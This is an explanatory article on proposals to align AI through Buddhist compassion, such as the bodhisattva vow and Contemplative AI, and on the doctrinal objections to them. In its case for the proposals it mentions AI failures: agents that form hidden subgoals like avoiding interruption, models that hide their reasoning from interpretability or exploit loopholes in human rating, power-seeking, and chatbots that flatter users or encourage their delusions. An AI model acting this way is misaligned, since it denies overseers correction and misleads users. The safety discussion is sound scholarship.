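# Criticisms of proposals to build AI around Buddhist compassion

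## Compassion in Buddhism and in proposals for AI

Since 2022, several groups of researchers, including Buddhist scholars and practitioners, have proposed designing artificial intelligence (AI) around compassion as Buddhists understand it. Their usual model is the bodhisattva vow, a promise to attain awakening for the sake of every being that can suffer. A compassion-centred proposal is any plan that makes care for the suffering of all beings the main drive or guiding principle of an AI system. These proposals vary considerably in how technical they are, and only some include experiments. All of them borrow terms that have fairly exact meanings in Buddhism, and much of the disagreement is about how much of that meaning the terms keep when applied to AI.

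### What the Buddhist terms mean

Siddhartha Gautama, the Buddha, taught in northern India between the sixth and the fourth century BCE. By tradition his first sermon was on the four noble truths, which every Buddhist school accepts. The first is that life as ordinary beings live it is duḥkha, a Sanskrit word that translators usually render as "suffering". The second is that craving, together with the ignorance behind it, causes duḥkha. The third is that duḥkha can end, and the fourth is that the path to its end consists of ethical conduct, meditation and understanding.

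Duḥkha covers more than pain. It includes a toothache, but also the last evening of a good holiday, because the pleasure doesn't last, and, on the traditional analysis, the whole condition of depending on things that keep changing. One of the main AI proposals, *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), translates duḥkha as "stress", which it defines as the gap between a being's current state and the best state for it. This definition allows bacteria, people and software to be discussed in the same terms, but it also makes duḥkha more like an engineering quantity than it is in most Buddhist texts.

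Karma means intentional action, and the doctrine holds that such actions have consequences for whoever performs them, in this life or a later one. In traditional Buddhism, death leads to another birth, as a human, an animal, a god, a ghost or a being in hell, and this cycle continues until craving and ignorance end. The end of duḥkha is therefore also the end of rebirth. Scholars call teachings like these, which concern liberation or salvation, soteriological. All schools teach karma and rebirth, although many modern Buddhists, especially in the West, read them as metaphor or set them aside.

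All schools also deny that a person has a permanent, single self. An old parable compares the person to a chariot, of which nothing remains once the wheels, axle and frame are taken away. One life is causally connected to the next, but no soul passes between them.

Compassion (karuṇā) is the wish that beings be free from suffering. It too belongs to every school, as one of the four "divine abodes" that Buddhists cultivate in meditation, alongside loving-kindness, joy in the happiness of others, and equanimity. It differs from everyday compassion in that practitioners deliberately train it and widen it from people they love to strangers and enemies. It also differs in that its object is duḥkha in the full sense, so even a healthy, contented person warrants it.

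A bodhisattva is someone who has committed to attain awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. The bodhisattva vow belongs mainly to the Mahāyāna, or "Great Vehicle", a family of traditions that took shape around the beginning of the common era and now prevails in Tibet and most of East Asia. Mahāyāna teachers offer the vow to everyone. In Theravāda, the main tradition of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, the word "bodhisattva" refers chiefly to the Buddha in the lives before his awakening, and most followers aim at their own liberation.

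A version of the bodhisattva vow common in East Asia has four clauses: to save all beings, to end all afflictions, to learn all the teachings, and to reach the highest awakening. Those who take it promise to seek knowledge as well as to help others. Doctor and colleagues explain that, on the traditional account, a bodhisattva pursues omniscience to protect and provide for beings, and care and insight are not separate in essence.

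This insight is into emptiness (śūnyatā), the doctrine that nothing, including the self, has a fixed and independent nature. It does not mean that nothing exists. Theravāda writers speak of emptiness mostly in connection with the absence of a self. Mahāyāna philosophers, following Nāgārjuna in about the second century CE, extended it to everything, including goals, values and Buddhist doctrine itself. They also drew the ethical conclusion that if the line between oneself and others has no independent reality, one's own pain deserves no special concern and care should extend to everyone. This step is open to doubt. Doctor and colleagues rely on it, but they count the possibility of genuine care in a world without real individuals among the perennial problems of Buddhist philosophy.

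### How compassion became a design principle

The earliest writing on Buddhism and AI asked whether Buddhists should want AI at all. Promta and Himma (2008), in *Artificial intelligence in Buddhist perspective*, describe their paper as the first to clarify the Buddhist position. They regard AI as good only as a means. People may use it, like other tools, to satisfy their desires and their instinct to survive, or to get beyond those desires, which Promta and Himma consider the worthier aim.

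James Hughes, a former Buddhist monk who directs the technology think tank IEET, asked what designers would owe to the machine. According to Buddhistdoor Global's *The Dharmic Conundrum of AI* (2016), his 2012 chapter "Compassionate AI and Selfless Robots" draws on Buddhist psychology to argue that a machine could be sentient only if it had craving and the illusion of a self. Building a self-aware machine that could never see through that illusion would condemn it, much as rebirth as an animal condemns a being in traditional Buddhist thought. Giving a machine too much bliss would also be a mistake, because it could not feel for others who suffer. Hughes also thinks it wrong to create self-aware minds that serve only human needs, according to IEET's *Buddhism and Robot Ethics* (2015).

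Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, proposed a standard for the technology as a whole in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020). He called it "machine enlightenment", a combination of ethical and technical excellence. He explained why people need to aim for enlightenment with machines in an interview with The Good Robot, *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022).

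The 2022 paper was the first of the current compassion-centred proposals. Thomas Doctor, a Buddhist scholar in Kathmandu who founded the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, a research institute in Nepal, wrote it with the AI researcher Olaf Witkowski, the cognitive scientist Elizaveta Solomonova, the consultant Bill Duane and the biologist Michael Levin. Doctor and colleagues define care as concern for the relief of stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek such relief. On these definitions, the bodhisattva vow, which is unlimited in scope, becomes "a practical design principle" for advancing intelligence. They ask engineers to work towards agents capable of taking the vow, and to create only beings with a large, outward-facing capacity for compassion. The paper is conceptual, with an extended illustration from chess but no trained system, and in the conclusion they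 describe building such agents as a profound challenge.

At the 2023 Wisdom 2.0 Summit, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Buddhist teacher Jack Kornfield asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether the bodhisattva vow could underlie an AI. According to the Buddhism & AI Initiative's *Why Buddhism and AI?*, Altman joked that Kornfield might write ten pages on what the collective values should be and "we'd have the system just do that".

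A ten-page description of compassion would run into the specification problem, the difficulty of stating an objective so that a system pursuing it does what people meant. For example, a hospital manager told to shorten the waiting list can do so by treating more patients or by making it harder to get onto the list.

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, begin their survey of existing safety methods with a warning on this point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks it very hard, and perhaps impossible, for people to foresee every disastrous way in which a machine might achieve a specified objective. Their alternative, Contemplative AI, first appeared in April 2025. The team includes cognitive scientists, philosophers and a scholar of religion, and they want to build four principles into AI systems:

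- mindfulness, a continuous awareness of inner processes, so that a system notices stray subgoals of its own;
- emptiness, so that it treats its goals and beliefs as approximations and does not fixate on any of them;
- non-duality, a loosening of the strict boundary between self and other;
- boundless care for the flourishing of all beings, without favourites.

Laukkonen and colleagues would put these into the system's world model, its internal picture of how things work. Most current methods instead add constraints from outside. Intrinsic alignment means good behaviour that comes from a system's own understanding and values. They suggest routes ranging from a written constitution, which a model consults as it reasons, to a new architecture based on active inference, a theory that living things work by predicting their surroundings and acting to reduce surprise.

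They also ran a pilot, in which prompts built on the four principles improved the results of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a safety benchmark. That result is falsifiable, because anyone can rerun the benchmark and could find no improvement. It is harder to say what observation would count against the claim that a system has come to see the world wisely. A later study, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), found that contemplative prompts and dialogues shifted the beliefs about the world that models express, and could improve safety without more refusals of harmless requests. Whether the change in worldview causes the change in behaviour remains open.

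The Buddhism in Contemplative AI is modernist. Laukkonen and colleagues state in a footnote that they build on decades of research into "Buddhist modernist practices". Buddhist modernism refers to forms of Buddhism since the nineteenth century that stress meditation, reason and fit with science over ritual, cosmology and monastic life. A clinic that teaches mindfulness to patients with depression without mentioning rebirth draws on it. Many AI developers also draw on it. The Buddhism & AI Initiative calls them "Buddh-ish", meaning that they value deep meditative experience and look for a "secular awakening" but avoid the more religious trappings.

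The Initiative launched publicly in August 2025 with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The Initiative's co-founder Chris Scammell had been chief operating officer of Conjecture, an AI safety startup in London. The other leaders are the philosopher Peter Hershock, the chaplain Alex Sarkissian, and two former staff of Buddhist-linked institutions, Ryan Stagg and Austin Pick. Their first request is to Buddhists more than to engineers. Scammell, in *The Buddhism and AI Initiative*, describes the aim as getting Buddhism "up to speed" on AI as a stakeholder group, which is a large task because about half of the world's 600 million Buddhists live in China and the religion is highly decentralised. According to the Initiative's launch announcement, its leaders will map the existing work, then develop a vision for the field, and only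 then seek funding for projects, including technical ones.

The Initiative's members do not share one view of compassionate AI. In Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* (2025), Doctor, who is not on the Initiative's core team, recommends the vow as a framework for thinking about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence. Scammell, in the same article, is unsure that building and enlightening such a system is the way to a better future. Hershock objects to the usual goal of aligning AI with human interests, which he calls "the worst thing possible" from a Buddhist perspective, given what humans currently do to one another. Juewei Shi, a Buddhist nun who once developed AI for Singapore's government, notes that Buddhists have no central body like the Vatican that speaks for them all.

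### The question after Dharamsala

Many of these people met at the 39th Mind and Life Dialogue, in Dharamsala, India, on 14–16 October 2025. The Dialogues have brought scientists together with the Dalai Lama and other Buddhists since 1987. More than 120 people attended this one, which was about minds, AI and ethics. The programme from the Mind & Life Institute (2025) included the question of whether ethical values can be embedded in AI.

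Speakers gave compassion different roles. Scammell (2025) reports in *Compassion at the Frontier* that Thupten Jinpa, the Dalai Lama's English translator, wanted compassion to be a guiding principle for AI and a criterion for evaluating it. Jinpa also warned the audience never to attribute sentience to a machine. The two remarks are consistent if compassion is a standard people apply to AI rather than a state inside it. The monk Geshe Thabkhe went further and spoke of compassion at every stage: training for developers, contemplative texts in the training data, and ethical values in the systems, as the Contemplative AI team intends.

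According to the account on the Dalai Lama's website, *Mind & Life Dialogue XXXIX* (2025), the philosopher Shaun Gallagher said that a chatbot's "I feel compassion for you" is only words, and that simulating a thing differs from being it. Molly Crockett, a Princeton psychologist who moderated one of the panels, similarly argues in *What AI Can't Know* that nobody can program compassion, because ethical wisdom is embodied and relational.

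Scammell came home without resolving whether anyone can take compassion out of its context and instil it as a value in an AI system. He wrote that moving from lived experience to technology "is not trivial", and he also asked whether AI researchers might need compassion training themselves.

Critics have published little about these proposals specifically, and most of the arguments against them come from older disputes about mindfulness and AI safety. They amount to four objections. The first is that compassion gets its meaning from its religious path and becomes a different value when separated from it. The second is that companies will treat compassion as they treated corporate mindfulness, the meditation programmes that employers offer for focus, health or productivity, and will take the benefits without changing harmful practices. The third is that the idea is too vague for engineers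 to build from. The fourth is that if engineers do make it precise, it will fail as other value-laden objectives do, because the system will reduce a measurable proxy, such as reported distress, without reducing the suffering itself.

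## The case for building AI around compassion

The argument for intrinsic alignment starts from a prediction by Laukkonen and colleagues that outside checks on AI systems will weaken as the systems get stronger. They compare the overseers of a superintelligent system to a chess novice trying to outplay a grandmaster. The novice may know every rule and still not know which moves to worry about.

Laukkonen and colleagues describe weaknesses in the existing methods of aligning AI. Interpretability researchers look inside a model for harmful patterns of reasoning, but a model may become too complex to read or learn to disguise its reasoning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder in specialised or high-stakes work, and a capable model may find loopholes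 in the rating process. In value learning, a system infers what people want from what they do, but it can misread the context or fail when norms shift. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a scenario in which outside control weakens gradually and fails altogether once a system surpasses humanity's collective intelligence. The system's goals could then drift, and nobody would be able to correct them.

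Even if overseers could still enforce any rule they liked, they would face the specification problem. An instruction such as "refuse disallowed content" works well in a narrow task, but in open-ended work a system will meet cases that the rule's author never imagined. Moral axioms have the same weakness, because following one rigidly can do harm in a new context. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) adds that the list of harms to predict and ban grows with the number of things a system can do. Its sixteen authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

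Better reasoning alone does not solve the problem. Some recent models reason about a written policy before they answer, which Laukkonen and colleagues count as progress. But a model with bad underlying drives can still reason its way to the conclusions those drives favor, as people do. Buddhists trace this to ignorance (avidyā), in which a mind hides unwelcome evidence from itself.

Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that good conduct has to follow from how a system understands itself and others. They call this understanding a "Wise World Model" and want developers to instil it in an initial training period, while people can still shape the system. They give the example of a climber so set on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured climber. They argue that he would not need a rule to make him stop if he were fully present to the suffering in front of him.

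They also have a reason to expect such an understanding to last. If the world really is impermanent and interdependent, a system that sees it that way will keep finding evidence that it is right, whereas a rule imposed from outside gets no such support. They want the system to have enough humility to keep correcting itself by the time it reaches the "Dunning-Kruger phase", a dangerous period they foresee in which an AI outperforms people at many tasks but has a poor sense of its own limits.

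Proponents cite human contemplative practice as a precedent. At a 2025 symposium in London, Laukkonen described it as an "alignment algorithm" that has run on people for thousands of years, as Scammell reports in *Emptiness and Emerging AI*. On this account, meditators worked out how to make minds kinder and wiser, neuroscientists have spent recent decades modelling how those minds change, and AI researchers can now try to build the same changes into machines.

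### What each principle is meant to prevent

Laukkonen and colleagues chose their four principles because they think these describe reality rather than prescribe actions. Moral behaviour should then emerge from the description and adapt to the situation. Each principle also addresses a particular fear about advanced AI.

Mindfulness is the defence against hidden subgoals. A system that learns to pursue one goal may also develop another. For example, an agent that repairs software might come to avoid interruptions because they delay repairs. Laukkonen and colleagues borrow a three-layer model from research on meditation. The bottom layer perceives the world, the middle layer tracks what the system is attending to, and the top layer tracks how well the system monitors its own attention. Each layer can adjust the one below. If attention shifts towards an unexplained subgoal, the system can notice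 and redirect it, much as a meditator notices a stray thought and returns to the breath. The system should also watch for narrowness in general, including kinds that no designer has listed.

Understanding emptiness is meant to keep an AI from fixating on a goal. The standard example of such fixation is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because someone told it to make them. A system that understood emptiness would treat "make paperclips" as a rough and provisional statement of what somebody wanted.

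Laukkonen and colleagues give this a mathematical form. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a system multiplies its prior belief in a hypothesis by how well the hypothesis explains new evidence. They raise the prior to a power, α, which determines how much the prior counts. Suppose a system starts with odds of nine to one that people want more paperclips, then sees evidence that favours the opposite by three to one. If α is 1, as in the ordinary case, the odds are still three to one that people want more. If α is one half, the initial odds shrink to three to one, the new evidence makes them even, and the system has good reason to stop and ask.

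An engineer could set α low, but that would be another constraint imposed from outside. Laukkonen and colleagues would prefer the system to reach the insight itself, for instance by learning that everything it models is impermanent. An agent that expects the world to keep changing gives more weight to recent evidence and less to its habits. They consider emptiness almost obvious in the case of AI, since whatever a model represents is an approximation produced by its training.

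Non-duality addresses the risk that a system will treat others as adversaries. An agent that draws a sharp boundary around itself has interests to defend and treats everything outside it as a resource or an obstacle. Laukkonen and colleagues propose that the agent model itself and its surroundings as one interdependent process. It would still know which actions were its own, since it could not function otherwise. But it would have less reason to seize power in order to survive, and it would make a poor weapon because it would treat an attack on others as an attack on itself.

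A system could be watchful, flexible and unselfish and still do nothing for a drowning child. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "cold wisdom", and think care is needed to prevent it. The other principles may dissolve harmful motives, but they do not guarantee good ones. Care supplies a good motive by making the system treat the distress of others as an error to correct, which they also express as an equation. Care has to operate over long periods as well as short ones, because some distress serves a later good.

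Care without insight also fails. Proponents call it "dumb compassion" when a helper sacrifices everything for others without understanding what is causing their distress, or becomes attached to being the helper. Mahāyāna writers compare compassion and wisdom to the two wings of a bird.

### Three ways to build it

Laukkonen and colleagues propose three ways an engineer might make an AI agent contemplative, such as an agent that manages a hospital's waiting list. The three differ in how deeply they change the system.

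The deepest is *contemplative architecture*, in which the engineer builds the principles into the design of a new kind of system. The engineer could start by rebuilding a language model on active inference, with a tighter loop between perception and action. The engineer would represent the agent's target as a spread of possibilities about what the hospital wants, instead of the single number a conventional design might use. Patients' welfare would be among the quantities the agent tries to keep in a healthy range, and a monitoring module would check for new subgoals.

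Active inference is not yet ready for systems of this size, so Laukkonen and colleagues also list additions to existing language models:

- The engineer can require the agent to reason about everyone an action would affect before it uses a tool.
- The engineer can raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes its answers more varied, and sample several answers to expose assumptions it would otherwise keep.
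- The engineer can fine-tune the model so that its internal activity looks more alike when it processes "self" and "other". Other researchers have reported that this reduces deception.

The second route adapts Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against written principles and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revisions. The engineer first writes the principles, in what Laukkonen and colleagues call a "wisdom charter". One sample clause reads, "Regard every being's suffering as your own signal of misalignment". If the hospital agent drafted a plan to shorten the list by making referrals harder, it should identify in its critique the patients who would go untreated, then drop the plan in its revision. A classifier, a separate model that checks outputs against the charter, would block any that still violated it.

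The charter applies emptiness to itself by having the model treat all its directives, including the charter's own clauses, as guidelines that depend on context. The classifier could learn how much weight each clause deserves in a given situation. Because the charter is ordinary text, people can read and amend it, for example if the model becomes too cautious to be useful.

The third route is *contemplative reinforcement learning*. Many models now write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The engineer would score those steps as well as the answer. He or she would reward the hospital agent for recognizing that it had focused too narrowly on the length of the list, or for considering effects on patients a year ahead, and penalize it for treating one group's gain as another's loss. With enough repetition, the rewarded steps should become habits.

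Laukkonen and colleagues are encouraged by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, which paused partway through a hard mathematics problem and reconsidered its approach without being specifically trained to do so. They hope that reinforcement learning might eventually lead to forms of ethical reasoning no human has thought of. They compare this to move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016.

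The routes should also work differently as AI becomes more intelligent. A system with contemplative features in its foundations might keep itself aligned as it became more capable. Laukkonen and colleagues expect the charter and the reinforcement method to become more effective as models understand the principles better, because both work through language.

They think none of this requires a machine that feels anything, because functional analogues, such as flexible beliefs and a model of self and others as connected, may be enough to make the machine safer. They describe the result as the equivalent of enlightened action, possibly without the experience of enlightenment.

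### From principles to worldviews

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), by Edmundo Lopez-Sola, Shamil Chandaria and Ruben Laukkonen, takes the group's argument about depth further by distinguishing a model's persona from its worldview. A persona is a character the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant most users meet. A worldview is a wider set of beliefs about what is real, what can be known and whether people are good. The paper uses "belief" in a functional sense, meaning that a model believes something if treating it as a believer helps explain and predict what it does.

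Proponents give the example of two equally helpful and harmless assistants, one of which assumes human nature is selfish and the other that it is good. If a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly, the first assistant may advise caution and the second forgiveness. Neither has broken a rule, and inspecting their personas would show no difference.

Lopez-Sola and his co-authors rank interventions by how deeply they change the model. A filter changes only the model's output. A prompt or a conversation changes its context, fine-tuning changes its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and pretraining sets those weights in the first place. If worldviews form mainly in pretraining, then developers who want robustly good behaviour should start there, with what the paper calls "worldview training".

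*Positive Alignment* is partly a plan for building AI around compassion. Laukkonen and colleagues compare today's safety research to an earlier period in psychology, when researchers studied mental illness but did little work on living well. Developers remove bad material from training data, but they could also add good material, such as ethical writing from many cultures and examples of people reasoning carefully about relationships. Laukkonen and colleagues borrow the term "attractor" from the mathematics of changing systems, where it means a state that a system tends to settle into. Prohibitions push a model away from bad states but still allow many that are merely safe. A positive attractor would draw the model towards conduct that helps people flourish, and might also help it avoid unsafe conduct. A model drawn towards what is good for users would have little reason to flatter them,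 even though users often prefer flattery to the truth.

That paper presents contemplative AI as one of several approaches and leaves users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. *Toward Contemplative LLM* (2026), a more specialised project, offers a modular framework for adding contemplative principles to language models and evaluating the effect. It begins with mental health, where a badly judged answer can be especially harmful, and its developers plan to extend it to decision-making and moral reasoning.

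### Why the bodhisattva vow

Doctor and colleagues approach compassion from biology. Laboratories now produce beings that fit no familiar category, such as xenobots (tiny proto-organisms made from frog skin cells) and robots controlled by living brain tissue, and software agents add to the variety. People will have to decide what they owe such beings and what to expect from them. Doctor and colleagues argue that neither a being's material nor its origin can settle these questions.

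Doctor and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a spouse who receives an engineered kidney, which presumably leaves the marriage and its obligations unchanged. Surgeons then replace more organs, then part of the brain, then all of it, with every function preserved. It is hard to name the operation after which the spouse becomes a mere robot. They suggest looking instead at how much a being cares, or could come to care, about those around it. They think Buddhism is well prepared for this because its concern for "all sentient beings" never depended on a fixed list of species, like the animals Adam named in the Garden of Eden.

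To compare very different beings, they estimate the largest goal each can pursue and plot how far it extends in space and time. They call the result a cognitive light cone. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar in its immediate surroundings. A dog probably cannot care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months. People can work for things that will happen after they die. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to machine design and links it to a "radius of care". In its example, a human being can buy sugar to bake a cake and can also work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century.

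Cells show how such a radius might grow. Neighbouring cells can connect through channels called gap junctions, which let signalling molecules pass directly between their interiors. The molecules don't indicate which cell they came from, so a cell that receives an injury signal cannot tell whether the injury is its own. Any harm it does to its neighbour also affects it within seconds. Doctor and colleagues stress that the connected cells are no less selfish, but that each now serves a larger self. They think an artificial agent could develop similarly if the sensors that monitor its own state also monitored the states of others.

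Doctor and colleagues treat the bodhisattva vow as a design principle mainly because it commits an agent to the goal of enlarging its goals, rather than to widening its concern one goal at a time. Taking the vow does not immediately make people more powerful, but it commits them to every being, everywhere and for all time. This commitment can never be completed, and a bodhisattva accepts that gladly. Greater intelligence will not bring an end to problems either, because more capable agents notice more of them.

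A bodhisattva's task is broader than other sweeping ambitions because it requires discovering and responding to needs as varied as the beings who have them. A vow to know everything includes no drive to change anything. Someone who vows to subjugate the universe for pleasure is limited by one person's fairly predictable desires. Even Māra, the tempter in Buddhist scripture, who concerns himself with all beings, only wants them to stay as they are. Doctor and colleagues expect the bodhisattva's task to make an agent more intelligent as well as kinder, using definitions that link the two.

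Doctor also argues in Buddhistdoor's *Building Bodhisattvas* that the usual plan of aligning AI with human values assumes humanity has a coherent set of them. Human history suggests it doesn't, and even individuals have trouble saying consistently what they want. Doctor thinks the bodhisattva ideal can accommodate conflicting values because it is directed at the welfare of everyone who holds them. A system that understood emptiness could take each being's distress seriously without giving any one being ultimate priority.

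### Engineering compassion

In *Engineering Compassion*, Ty Sullberg draws on both groups and tries to state what engineers should aim for. Sullberg is a systems designer in Portland, Oregon, who has built software to help groups make decisions. He admits that "engineering compassion" sounds like a contradiction but points out that people already do something like it. Hospitals, public libraries and building codes, which feel nothing themselves, extend human care further than any individual could.

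Sullberg doubts that anyone can fully specify compassion as a quality of awareness. It is easier to describe what only resembles it. Buddhist teachers use the term "near enemy" for a state that looks like a virtue from outside, as pity looks like compassion. Sullberg identifies three near enemies in AI systems and pairs each with a quality that a compassionate system would need.

| Near enemy | Example in AI | Quality needed |
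|---|---|---|
| Attachment to a fixed outcome | A chatbot that maximises engagement flatters users to hold their attention | Equanimity: the system responds to distress, but its own stability does not depend on relieving it |
| Too narrow a circle of concern | A medical system recommends different care for identical cases because of a patient's race or income | Non-exclusion: the system rules out no class of beings in advance |
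| Failure to see who is suffering | In 2025, GPT-4o missed warning signs and encouraged some users' delusions | Recognition: the system notices beings unlike itself and finds out what they need |

Sullberg requires a caring machine to have equanimity because a system with its own stability at stake would try to force a result, while a system with equanimity can stay responsive, even to suffering that it cannot relieve. Non-exclusion is his engineering version of "for the sake of all sentient beings". A designer cannot compute the welfare of infinitely many beings, but can give a system a very permissive starting assumption about whose distress might count.

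Sullberg regards RLHF and Constitutional AI as honest attempts to combine intelligence with care, but he thinks they are weak because they treat values as a list of constraints. In living things, capability and care developed together, whereas large language models acquired capability without that shared development. He suggests that an AI might have to develop compassion in stages, as people do, starting with concern for itself and widening that concern through practice. The Buddha's Eightfold Path could then apply to AI too.

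He also addresses the worry that a machine built to care would manage people for their own good, and the question of who would decide what counts as care. He answers that compassion responds to suffering as it arises and does not depend on a fixed idea of the good life, so a compassionate system would make people freer.

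## The objection that compassion loses its meaning outside the Buddhist path

Dolma Gunther runs the Khyentse Vision Project, which translates the works of Tibetan masters with some help from AI tools. In *Magic or Mayhem*, Gunther states the objection most bluntly, writing that Buddhism that has been taken out of its setting, diluted or turned into pop psychology "has no meaningful resources left to offer" on the hardest questions about AI. Gunther thinks a useful contribution depends on accurate texts, teachers who can pass on what they received from their own teachers, and a living community of practitioners.

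Gunther does not name any compassion-centred proposals, but the argument applies to them because each takes compassion from Buddhism and leaves out most of the religion. Whether that matters depends on the role compassion plays on the Buddhist path and how much that role relies on the parts left out.

### Compassion on the path

The best-known account is the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a long poem by the Indian monk Śāntideva. Garfield, in *What is it like to be a bodhisattva?*, dates it to the eighth century and says Tibetans regard it as the principal source of Mahāyāna ethics. In Douglas Duckworth's 2025 translation, *The Way of the Bodhisattva*, the speaker doesn't take the vow until the third chapter. The second chapter is preparation, and much of it is frightening. The speaker makes offerings to the buddhas, bows to preceptors and masters, and confesses the harm he has done in this life and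 in earlier ones. He imagines dying among relatives who cannot help him, while the henchmen of the Lord of Death take hold of him.

He waits until then to promise to seek awakening for the benefit of beings and to train for it in stages, as earlier buddhas did. The promise takes two verses. In the surrounding verses he gives away his body and wishes to become a doctor for the sick, food in a famine and a bridge for anyone who needs to cross. In Adam Pearcey's translation of Śāntideva's *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, he calls the buddhas as witnesses, and his service is to last until beings "pass beyond saṃsāra's pain", saṃsāra being the cycle of rebirth. Food and medicine count as help towards that end.

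Śāntideva treats breaking the bodhisattva vow as a grave matter. He writes that someone who intends to give away an ordinary thing and then keeps it may become a hungry ghost, and that a bodhisattva who gives up has deceived all beings. He accepts that people should reconsider rash promises, but he makes an exception for this vow because he and the buddhas have examined it. His position is hard to reconcile with Contemplative AI, in which a system treats all its directives as provisional. Mahāyāna philosophers would say that the vow is also empty and still binds at the everyday level. But they teach emptiness to people who have already taken the vow, and Nāgārjuna compared a student who misunderstands emptiness to someone who picks up a snake by the wrong end.

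After taking the vow, practitioners train in the exchange of self and other. They first reflect that everyone wants to be happy and to avoid pain. Then they imagine being someone poorer or less admired, look back at themselves from that position, and let themselves feel that person's envy. They do the same as a rival, and as someone who looks down on them. The Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.136* gives the verse that sums up the exercise, in which the practitioner surrenders to others and adopts them as "my self". A nineteenth-century commentary by Minyak Kunzang Sönam, which the Tsadra Foundation also publishes, explains that practitioners do this because cherishing oneself is the source of all faults and cherishing others is the source of everything good.

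The AI proposals rely heavily on an argument in the same chapter that suffering has no owner, so nobody has grounds for removing only their own. The translation reproduced by the Tsadra Foundation reads, "Since pain is pain, it is to be dispelled." Laukkonen and colleagues use a version of this argument when they say that insight into non-duality logically equates the suffering of others with one's own.

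The argument may not work on its own. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) report that the verses on ownerless suffering appear to be later additions to a shorter poem, and stress that the work had ritual and performative roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Śāntideva himself the likely reviser, so the verses may still reflect his thought, but he seems to have been able to teach compassion without them.

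Harris (2018) compares Śāntideva with the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who also denied that a person is anything beyond a body and a series of connected mental events. Susan Wolf replied to Parfit that nothing about how to live follows from this. A father can accept that his daughter is a bundle of processes and still love her more than he loves a stranger. Harris thinks this reply also works against Śāntideva, unless one adds Buddhist beliefs about impermanence and suffering. If clinging to a self that cannot last is itself a cause of suffering (duḥkha), the father has a reason to cling less that the metaphysics alone did not give him. On this reading, no-self supports compassion only in combination with the doctrine of duḥkha, so a designer who drops the doctrine can't rely on no-self to lead to compassion. Mahāyāna writers also hold that arhats, the liberated disciples of early Buddhism,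 have seen through the self, yet criticise them for not taking the bodhisattva vow, which suggests that this insight may not be enough for compassion.

Candrakīrti, a seventh-century philosopher, begins his *Madhyamakāvatāra* by praising compassion before he praises the buddhas. He distinguishes three kinds of compassion by how the compassionate person sees other beings. In the simplest kind, the person sees beings who cling to "I" and "mine" and rise and fall through their rebirths like buckets in a well. In a deeper kind, the person sees them as changing from moment to moment, like the moon's reflection in rippling water. In the deepest kind, the person sees that they are empty, as the reflection is empty of any moon. Compassion and insight therefore grow together, and even the simplest kind of compassion involves seeing beings as subject to rebirth.

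The vow is also an institution. The *Bodhisattvabhūmi*, a manual that many Buddhists ascribe to the fourth-century monk Asaṅga, describes a ceremony in which a candidate asks an experienced bodhisattva for the precepts. The teacher questions the candidate and announces the undertaking to the buddhas in every direction. Four offences count as defeats:

- praising oneself and belittling others for the sake of gain;
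- refusing, out of stinginess, to share goods or teachings;
- staying angry and rejecting an apology;
- repudiating the bodhisattva teachings and promoting counterfeit ones.

There are some forty lesser offences, such as neglecting the sick, and a bodhisattva who commits one confesses it to someone else.

None of this requires monastic life, since Asaṅga allows laypeople to take the precepts, and allows them to do so alone before an image of the Buddha if no teacher is available. Vimalakīrti, the hero of a popular Mahāyāna sūtra, is a rich householder who visits taverns and gambling houses to teach and who out-argues the Buddha's leading monks. But he shares their belief in rebirth and liberation, and he explains his illness by saying he is sick because all beings are sick.

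Asaṅga divides a bodhisattva's ethics into restraint, the gathering of virtue and work for the benefit of others, and he puts restraint first, which is a problem for the case for intrinsic alignment. Laukkonen and colleagues present Buddhism as a tradition in which benevolence comes from ways of seeing rather than rigid rules, but Buddhists have used both. A fully ordained Theravāda monk follows 227 rules while he develops insight, and he lives among other monks who notice when he breaks one. That history is some evidence for inner training combined with rules, confession and supervision, but only weak evidence for inner training alone. In practice, the Contemplative AI plan is closer to the tradition than its rhetoric is, since its charter and classifier partly serve as precepts.

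### Suffering as "stress"

The proposals also change what compassion is about. Buddhist texts sort duḥkha (suffering) into ordinary pain, the suffering of change, and the suffering of conditioned existence. The third kind arises because a body and mind exist only while countless causes sustain them, and nobody controls those causes. The philosopher Vasubandhu says ordinary people don't notice it, just as the palm of the hand doesn't feel an eyelash, but it hurts those who have understood it, as an eyelash hurts the eye.

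Doctor and colleagues define stress as the distance *d*(*c*, *o*) between a being's current state *c* and its optimal state *o*, so stress is zero when the two coincide. Pain fits this definition well. The suffering of change fits if stress is measured over a long enough period, because a gap that has closed will open again. The suffering of conditioned existence does not fit. A healthy, contented king with everything he wants is in his optimal state, so his stress is zero, but on the Buddhist analysis his condition is still suffering (*duḥkha*).

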